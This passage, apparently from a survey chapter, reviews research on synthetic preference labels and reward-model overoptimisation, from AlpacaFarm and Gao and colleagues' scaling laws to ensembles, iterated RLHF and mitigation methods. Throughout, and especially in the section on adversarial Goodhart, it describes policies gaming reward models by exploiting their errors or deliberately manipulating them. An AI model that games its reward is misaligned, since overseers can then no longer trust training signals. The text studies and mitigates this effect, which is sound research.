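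Both models are likely to struggle with close pairs. Suppose neither model makes a mistake on the easy half of the pairs. On the other half, the large model matches people 60% of the time and the small model matches the large one 80% of the time. The overall rates are still 80% and 90%, but the small model now matches people on 78% of pairs. Since the true figure can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, testing the small model directly on human labels is better than calculating its accuracy from the other two rates.

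### AlpacaFarm's comparison of training methods

*AlpacaFarm* was the main early test of whether simulated labels lead researchers to the same conclusions as human ones. Its 13 simulated labellers were five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts included instructions to favour long or short answers. Dubois and colleagues wanted to reverse a quarter of the verdicts, so they replaced half of them with random choices, which also halved the cost. A thousand training labels cost $6, a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

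A crowdworker's verdict differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time. The equivalent figure was 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt and 26% for the 13 simulated labellers before the coin tosses added noise. The noise raised the simulated labellers' figure to 43%, so the final simulator was less consistent than the crowdworkers.

Dubois and colleagues chose a noise level of 25% because it was the lowest they tried at which heavy optimisation made the policy worse, as it did with human labels. This weakens one part of the validation, since the simulator reproduced the decline partly because they had chosen the noise level to produce it.

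The human labels also came from a small, selected group. Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with them most often on a test of 25 questions. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. The final validation used feedback from 13 people. Selecting labellers this way may have made human and simulated labels look more alike than they would in a wider population.

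For the main test, the researchers ran each training method twice, once with simulated labels for both training and evaluation and once with human labels for both. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each policy's answers to Davinci003's. Most figures have a margin of about 1.7 points.

| Policy | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
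| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting policy, trained on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Expert iteration trains the policy on its own best-of-n answers, and Binary FeedME trains it on the preferred answer from each pair. The two rankings differ only in how they order the starting policy and the policy trained on 52,000 examples. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.94. It rises to 0.98 when existing models such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA are included, but those models vary so much in quality that even a mediocre judge would put most of them in the right order.

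The sizes of the gains transferred less well, so a researcher using the simulator would have picked the best method but badly misjudged some of the others. PPO improved on the starting policy by about 10 points with simulated labels and 11 with human labels. Expert iteration gained 5 points with simulated labels but only 1.4 with human labels, which is within the margin of error. Binary FeedME made no difference with simulated labels but made the policy 6 points worse with human labels.

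The best weight for the KL penalty, written τ in the earlier formula, also differed, at 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues attribute such differences to the scale of the reward model's scores, and the added noise is one likely reason the scale changed. If an answer wins 95% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry score gap is 2.9. Reversing a quarter of the verdicts reduces that share to 72.5% and the gap to 1.0. The best policy depends on the reward divided by τ, so smaller gaps need a smaller τ. Using the simulated setting with human labels would make the penalty ten times too weak.

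### Similar policies from different labels

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a similar comparison without a language model. They trained a simulated two-legged body to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, labellers compared pairs of movements, and the reward model and policy then trained on the results. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the human label. The synthetic labels came from the task's own hand-written reward function, which served as a gold reward.

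The researchers scored each policy with that same reward function. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the function.

| Task | Matching labels, first round | Score after first round (human / synthetic) | Score after last round (human / synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

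Human and synthetic labels agreed least often on the running task, yet they produced the most similar policies there after the first round. At that stage, human labels gave better results on all three tasks, even though the policies were ultimately scored with the same function that had generated the synthetic labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people did better because they could declare a tie, whereas the synthetic labeller always picked a winner. Averaged over the period up to the last round of feedback, the two kinds of label produced scores within 0.02 of each other on every task.

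After the last round, the policies trained on synthetic labels pulled ahead. By then most of the movements looked roughly right, and people found it harder to steer the policy towards the exact target. The policy that people had trained to walk was running, with both feet leaving the ground at once. The scoring favours synthetic labels, because any difference between what people wanted and what the function rewards counts against the human labels.

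Agreement among the labellers was a poor predictor of how well the trained policies performed. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just as the human-trained policies fell behind. Training only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement did not reliably help either. For walking, it gave a score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. Pairs that labellers disagree on may be worth keeping because the reward model can learn from them that two options are about equally good.

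Label agreement can mislead because it counts every mismatch equally. A judge that rarely errs but sometimes prefers a dangerous answer to a safe one may do much more damage than a judge that often picks the slightly worse of two good answers, even though the first has higher agreement.

### Which tests predict the trained policy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, looked for tests of reward models that would predict how well the policies trained with them perform. They had nine reward models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and turned the scores into preference labels. They then trained nine copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on each reward model's labels, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without scoring new answers during training. They put the policies on Chatbot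 Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes.

The best policy scored 1,216 on the site's rating scale, and the original Llama model scored 1,178. On the usual version of that scale, that gap means people would prefer the best policy over the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, produced policies that scored slightly below the original, though the differences were within the margin of error. A reward model with 8 billion parameters produced the second-best policy, so size alone was a bad way to choose a source of labels.

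The most useful predictor was simple pairwise accuracy on human preferences, which correlated with the final ratings at about 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak, even if the reward model is accurate on average.

How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots predicted almost nothing about how useful it was for training. A ranking combines thousands of comparisons, so a reward model can misjudge many individual answers and still put the chatbots in the right order, but training uses the individual judgements. This is a reason for caution about the 0.98 correlation in *AlpacaFarm*, which partly reflects how well the simulator ranked existing models.

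Scores on RewardBench, the public test used in *RM-Distiller*, correlated negatively with the final ratings. All nine reward models scored well on that test, so the result means that small differences between high scores are a poor basis for choosing a model, not that high scores are harmful in general.

With only nine policies, all these correlations are uncertain. A rough 95% interval for 0.77 runs from 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures across many categories, so the best one probably looks better than it is. They used a single base model and did not test PPO, in which the policy keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score.

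Later work suggests that the results of PPO and similar methods are harder to predict. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its test predicted best-of-n results well. High accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results, which also depended on the training set-up. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, although its largest reward model produced the best one.

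*R-Align* (2026) compared two prompted judges, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, that had similar accuracy on three public tests. Each judge supplied the rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with the smaller judge kept improving on independent tests, while the performance of the policy trained with the larger judge collapsed.

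One response is to weight mistakes by how much they harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some ranking errors have no effect on training and a few help it. Across three families of language model, accuracy measures that allow for this usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still weak in some cases, so for now developers have to train a policy and have people judge its answers to find out whether the large model's labels produce a good one.

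### People who disagree with one another

All these checks are harder to interpret when people want different things. Collecting more votes per pair reduces the effect of disagreement that comes from carelessness or close calls, but when the disagreement comes from stable differences in taste, more votes only measure the split more precisely. A developer can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by showing the same people the same pairs twice, because careless labellers will contradict themselves while people with different tastes will repeat their earlier choices.

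Suppose 80% of people always prefer a brief answer and 20% always prefer a detailed one. Two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time. A large model that always picks the brief answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time, so it looks better than a human labeller. Replacing one of three people with this model would raise average agreement from 68% to 76%, and the model would easily pass the test by Omar and colleagues. But it would always be wrong for the 20% who prefer detail. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test while fitting a smaller group poorly, and propose running the test separately for each group. This works only if the developer knows which groups matter and which labellers belong to them.

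Soft labels record the split but do not solve the problem. A label of 0.8 for the brief answer gives it a score advantage of log 4, about 1.4. If the original policy wrote brief and detailed answers equally often, optimising with τ = 1 would make brief answers four times as common as detailed ones, which matches the split among people. With τ = 0.2, brief answers would be about 1,000 times as common. The people who wanted detail would almost never get it, even though the reward model had learned the population's preferences perfectly.

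The large model could instead imitate individual people. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tested this with about 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market. Each person compared ten pairs of property descriptions and explained their choices. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then read some of each person's choices and reasons and predicted the rest.

The large model predicted people's choices correctly 61.6% of the time. It scored above 50% for 79.2% of the participants, but with so few predictions per person, random guessing would do the same for up to about half of them. Yang concluded that the accuracy was too low for the model to replace human evaluation reliably. More than half of its errors had no clear explanation. Others arose because it favoured longer descriptions, or because people's choices contradicted the preferences they had stated beforehand.

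A newer model might match people's ratings more closely, but recent models still have trouble predicting them. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tested how well language models predict how individual learners would rate feedback on their work. Without examples of a learner's ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only about 0.1 for many models. Examples helped every model, but the highest correlation, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, was only 0.48.

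It may be worth testing whether reward models can predict what a particular person would prefer, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does. Its scores tracked the quality of policies produced by best-of-n and PPO more closely than those of other public tests. To train a small model on individual preferences, a developer has to give it information about the user along with the prompt and answer, because otherwise it must give an answer the same score for everyone.

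## Measuring how far the small model can be optimised

Optimisation tends to find answers that the small model overrates, so a developer needs to know how far a policy can move before the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI designed the experiment that researchers still use to measure this.

### The original experiment

The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human choices for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It compared pairs of answers from a policy and produced 100,000 hard labels. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of these for testing and used the rest to train small models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the small models, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward as optimisation progressed. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few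 had 6 billion.

To make the results comparable, they set the original policy's average reward to zero and the variance of the gold reward to one. They also recalibrated the small models with soft labels.

Using human labellers instead of the gold model would have been impractical. Estimating a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so measuring ten small models at 20 stages of optimisation each would take 500,000. At the crowdworker rate in *AlpacaFarm*, that would cost about $150,000. The differences between neighbouring stages may also be smaller than one point, in which case detecting them would take even more comparisons.

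A gold model also makes it cheap to measure best-of-n for many values of n at once. The experimenter draws one large set of answers, scores them all with both models and sorts them by proxy reward. Simple counting then gives the chance that each answer would win a smaller draw. With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so the expected gold reward is

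R = (3/6) × R₁ + (2/6) × R₂ + (1/6) × R₃

where R₁ is the gold reward of the answer with the highest proxy reward, and so on. One set of 60,000 answers gives an estimate for every n up to 60,000, but it needs a gold score for almost every answer in the set.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rises and then falls, and that a simple formula fits the curve for each of the two optimisation methods. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because for small changes to the policy, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

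Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

*R* is the gold reward. A larger *a* makes the curve rise faster, and a larger *b* makes it turn down sooner. The researchers estimate both numbers from the data, separately for each method.

For best-of-n, the formula expands to R = a·d − b·d², which has a slope of a − 2b·d. The slope is zero at the peak, so

d = a/(2b)

and the gold reward there is a²/(4b). Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at just under 148 draws. These are made-up values, but they give a curve of the right general shape.

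| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 nats | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.66 |

In this example, drawing 60,000 answers is barely better than drawing four. Quality declines slowly, however, and would not fall back to the policy's original level until about 24 million draws.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, so the position of the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, but lowering b to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats. A developer who used the formula to decide when to stop training would need a precise estimate of b.

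Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then put it to a demanding test by running an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the results matched the prediction well. The test remains valid even though the KL formula for best-of-n gives only an upper limit, as Beirami and colleagues later proved. The KL value here is just another way of writing n, so the experiment tested how the gold reward changes with the number of draws.

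The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose it. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong near the start of training. They tried alternatives without this flaw, but these either predicted later results less accurately or needed an extra parameter.

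They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It rose roughly linearly with d, but a linear fit predicted it poorly at high divergences. This limits the practical use of their results, because the proxy reward is usually the only score a developer can see during training.

The formulas also describe averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest of ten answers, and that answer had a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers was a confused one about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55, although most people would think "A sponge" was the better answer.

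### What moves the peak

Small models with more parameters can be optimised further before the gold reward starts to fall. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size, and only b fell as the models grew. A developer could therefore train a few small reward models and estimate how high the gold reward would peak with a larger one.

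More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the pattern was less regular. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law for the number of labels. Below about 2,000 comparisons, small models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same labels several times did not help. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for a model that guesses. After one pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same amount of training as four passes over 2,000, it was 0.655.

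Larger models learned faster above this threshold but did not reach it much sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this, so the threshold may be specific to their set-up. They also suspected that two small models with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more training data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

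The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference to how soon it found the small model's mistakes. The policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence that much larger policies would behave the same way.

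The optimisation method mattered more. As in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n. It needed more both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Each PPO step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, though PPO eventually reached a higher gold reward.

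Adding a KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalised policies reached a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones but the same gold reward, and they stopped at an earlier point on the gold curve. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warned that its effect might depend heavily on the training settings.

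### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used two versions of it to explain the two parts of their formulas.

The regressional Goodhart effect comes from random error. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Answers with very high proxy rewards tend to be good, but they also tend to have been lucky with the noise. On average,

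gold reward = proxy reward × V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V is the variance. If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8. Answers with a proxy reward of 1 have an average gold reward of 0.8, and answers with a proxy reward of 3 average 2.4. The developer gets less than the proxy reward promises, but more optimisation always helps.

Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the small model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the small model may learn that length is good without limit. Optimisation then keeps lengthening answers even after extra length starts to make them worse. On this reading, the regressional effect explains why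 a is smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, and the extremal effect explains most of b. The smaller b of larger reward models would then mean that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says the formulas might fail for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating the small model, an effect it calls adversarial Goodhart. The policies in the experiments were too weak to do this, so the data don't show what it would look like. This is a concern partly because a small, well-aimed change can do a lot of damage at a low KL divergence. If the original policy uses some trick in one answer in 1,000, a policy that always uses it can be as little as log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, away. The formulas describe optimisation that gradually drifts into the small model's mistakes, whereas a policy that understood the small model could go straight to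 the worst of them.

The curve can take another shape even without manipulation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with an exact calculation for a policy with only a few possible answers. In one case, the proxy overrates bad answers that the policy rarely gives, and the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 as optimisation gets stronger, then drops to 0.40. In the other, the proxy's largest error is on an answer that the policy already gives often, and the true reward falls from the start. Keeping the policy close to its starting point does not prevent this fall, because the starting policy already gives the overrated answer often.

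The rise and fall has nevertheless appeared in different settings. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studied DPO and similar methods, using a gold model to supply the labels and judge the results. It fitted the curve from Gao and colleagues to the policies' win rates.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240 of training, when the gold score peaked at 31%. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, but the gold score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

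### Combining several small models

If small models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five copies of each small model on the same labels, varying only the order of the training data and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

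They tried three ways to combine the five scores. One takes the average and another takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty weighting, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R = average − λ × variance

Suppose the five models score one answer 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.9, and all five score another answer 1.5. The 4.9 is probably a mistake, but it raises the first answer's average to 1.8, so averaging favours that answer. Taking the lowest score gives the first answer 0.8, and uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5 gives it 0.59, so both of these methods pick the second answer, on which the models agree.

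Coste and colleagues also reversed 25% of the gold model's labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among people. They ran best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, which took about 700 GPU-hours. Combining the scores of several 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The gold reward never fell when they combined scores by taking the lowest score or by uncertainty weighting, but it did fall with averaging when the labels were noisy.

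Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Using the lowest score or uncertainty weighting reduced it, but prevented it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. That small penalty barely lowered the gold reward. A single small model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which made the final policy noticeably worse. These results suggest that a policy trained on a combined score can move further from its starting point before it needs a penalty to stop it.

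The benefit held for small models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so combining models adds to the gain from making each one larger. Adding a fourth model still helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained their reward models on human labels and used larger models only to judge the resulting policies. They pretrained five versions of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and turned each version into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet two reward models built from different pretrained versions disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

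They could then compare ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, with ensembles whose members had each been pretrained separately. When best-of-n used a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, the larger judge preferred the chosen summary to the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. However, pretraining five models is very expensive, and most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained.

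Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than another does. When the models are combined, the lowest score would then always come from the lower-scoring model, even if its judgement was worse. To make scores from different models comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues also added a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

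Neither kind of ensemble fully stopped overoptimisation with PPO. The gold curve fell least often with separately pretrained models, but the policy still learned tricks that every member rewarded. For example, about 8% of the helpful answers in the preference data contained lists, whether labellers had preferred or rejected the answer. After optimisation against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Disagreement between members can only reveal a mistake that some of them avoid, and the judge may share the mistake too. Measured overoptimisation was greater with a separate judge that had not learned from the same preference data than with the larger reward model, which had learned from it.

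The two teams may have reached different conclusions partly because they optimised to different degrees. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for a fixed 3,000 steps in most experiments, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly until it stopped changing. The source of the labels also differed. If a gold model is easier to copy than a group of people, Coste and colleagues' experiments would make an ensemble look more reliable than it would be in a product.

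An ensemble also requires running several models on every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving one model three output layers, each producing its own score. With a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, this design reached about the same gold reward as three separate models.

### Labelling the optimised policy's answers

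A more direct remedy is to pause optimisation partway, have the large model label the new policy's answers, and retrain the small model with these labels. The small model then learns from the kinds of answers that optimisation has started to produce.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new small model for each round. Each round covers d/k, so it adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up the k rounds gives

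R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of retraining. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.8, when d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the reward to 4.3. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the calculation to fail once the rounds became very short.

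Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the small reward models had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. After the first round, the gold reward collapsed at divergences above about 200 nats and ended below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergences, although slight overoptimisation remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

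Training on the labels from all rounds together worked best. Part of this advantage came from more data, since the last small model learned from four times as many labels as the first. But using only the latest 1,000 labels also worked much better than the first round, so newer answers help even when the number of labels stays the same. The first round may also have been unusually poor, because Gao and colleagues' small models needed more than 1,000 comparisons to learn much.

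Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also important, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better small model. This is a problem for Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that each round builds on the last. Their assumption might still hold if every round stopped well before the gold reward peaked, but Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps of PPO in each round and often went past the peak.

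Averaging the small models from all four rounds was no better than using only the latest one. Averaging helped more when the small models were larger, with 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round it came close to the results of pooling all the labels. However, pooling makes each round take longer to train than the one before.

### Remedies that need only one small model

Since the gold reward falls mainly because of unfamiliar answers, several newer methods try to recognise such answers or limit how much the policy learns from them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes BSPO, which discourages the policy from moving towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The researchers tested it with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and a small model based on TinyLlama. Both ordinary PPO and PPO using the lowest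 score from an ensemble overoptimised early. With BSPO, the proxy and gold rewards both kept rising throughout the run.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether training pushes each answer in the right direction. In the kind of reinforcement learning used in the paper, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average. A small scoring error can do real damage if it moves a bad answer from just below average to just above it.

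Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the small model's output layer would have to change before the advantage switched sign:

Δ = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group average)

The features are the numbers that the small model computes just before it outputs a score. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how conservative the method is. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the feature distance is 2. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 has Δ = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so its advantage is multiplied by 0.6. An answer with an advantage of 0.1 has Δ = 0.1/2 = 0.05, so its advantage is multiplied by −1, and training makes the answer less likely even though its score was above average.

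Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with ordinary training, an uncertainty-weighted ensemble, BSPO and another method for a single reward model. A gold model judged summaries and answers to AlpacaFarm prompts, and SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings. Unlike the other remedies, it needs neither additional reward models nor the existing one's training data, so a developer can use it with a reward model from another company. But it reacts only to scores that a small change would reverse, so if the small model is confidently wrong about an answer, Δ is large and the policy learns the mistake almost in full.

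With best-of-n, a developer can limit optimisation by drawing fewer answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a procedure that finds the n at which the true reward peaks. To test different ways of selecting answers, the researchers treated a reward model's scores as the truth and made a proxy by corrupting the highest scores, so that the best of these top answers got the lowest proxy scores. HedgeTune needs some true scores to compare with the proxy, and a large model can supply them if its judgement is good enough.

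Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract its prediction error, multiplied by a constant, from the reward. They tested this on questions with known answers, so their results do not depend on a gold model's scores. The table shows the share of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512 draws.

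| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two tests that differed from the penalty network's training data, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better than combining the two. The reward model was apparently so unreliable on those tests that using its scores made the results worse. The calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also shows a weakness of favouring typical answers. If the reward model's worst mistake is on an answer that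 the policy already gives often, the penalty barely changes that answer's score.

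## How many labels to generate, and for which answers

Labels from a large model are so cheap that a developer has to decide when to stop collecting them. Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the gold reward grows with the number of labels, and Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a small model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move up to K nats from where it started, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

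√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy cannot move far enough to benefit from more labels, and if log M is smaller, the labels contain too little information to justify moving it further.

### Two limits on the gain

The formula comes from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. The large model compares M pairs, chosen without regard to their rewards, and the policy then picks a relevant answer. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the original policy satisfies

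gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first half of the proof concerns divergence. The cheapest way to raise the average of a normal distribution is to shift the whole distribution upwards, and a shift of z standard deviations costs z²/2 nats. A budget of K nats therefore allows a shift of √(2K) standard deviations. Two nats allow a shift of two, but a shift of four takes eight nats. To cover every other way of spending the budget, the proof shows that for any positive number t,

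gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit would apply even to a policy that knew the gold reward of every answer.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In this model the labels give no information about any other answer, so picking an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the labelled answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even with their exact gold rewards, the policy could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of picking an unlabelled answer.

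If p is 0.01, for example, 600 comparisons include up to 12 relevant answers, and the gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, there are up to 6,000 relevant answers, but the limit rises only to 4.2.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit by using all the labels to compare every pair in one set of about √(2M) answers. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 answers, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant one. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when both budgets are large. Random errors in the labels reduce the gain for small datasets but do not change the form of the law.

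### Setting the divergence budget

The result implies that the budget K should grow in step with log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real product, so a developer can use this to decide how fast to raise the budget but not where to start. Ten times as many labels justify up to log 10, or 2.3, more nats, which with best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many answers. In the construction that ranks one set of answers, the useful budget grows only with log √M, so ten times as many labels justify 1.15 more nats, or about three times as many draws. A developer who has found the best n for one dataset could therefore search between about three and ten times that n when the dataset grows tenfold.

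In the theoretical model, the gain stops rising when the budget is excessive but doesn't fall, because the proxy reward is the best possible estimate from the labels. A real small model also overrates unfamiliar answers, which is why the gold reward eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The law describes how high the gold reward can peak, but not how steeply it declines afterwards.

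### The test with up to 300,000 labels

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained small models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each prompt had 300 pairs of answers, and they enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of prompts from two (600 comparisons) to 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192.

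For each candidate law, they fitted a curve of the form a + b·f(M) to the peaks from ten dataset sizes. The table shows each curve's R² (the share of the variation in the peaks that it accounts for) for the 0.6-billion-parameter model with noiseless labels.

| Form of f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

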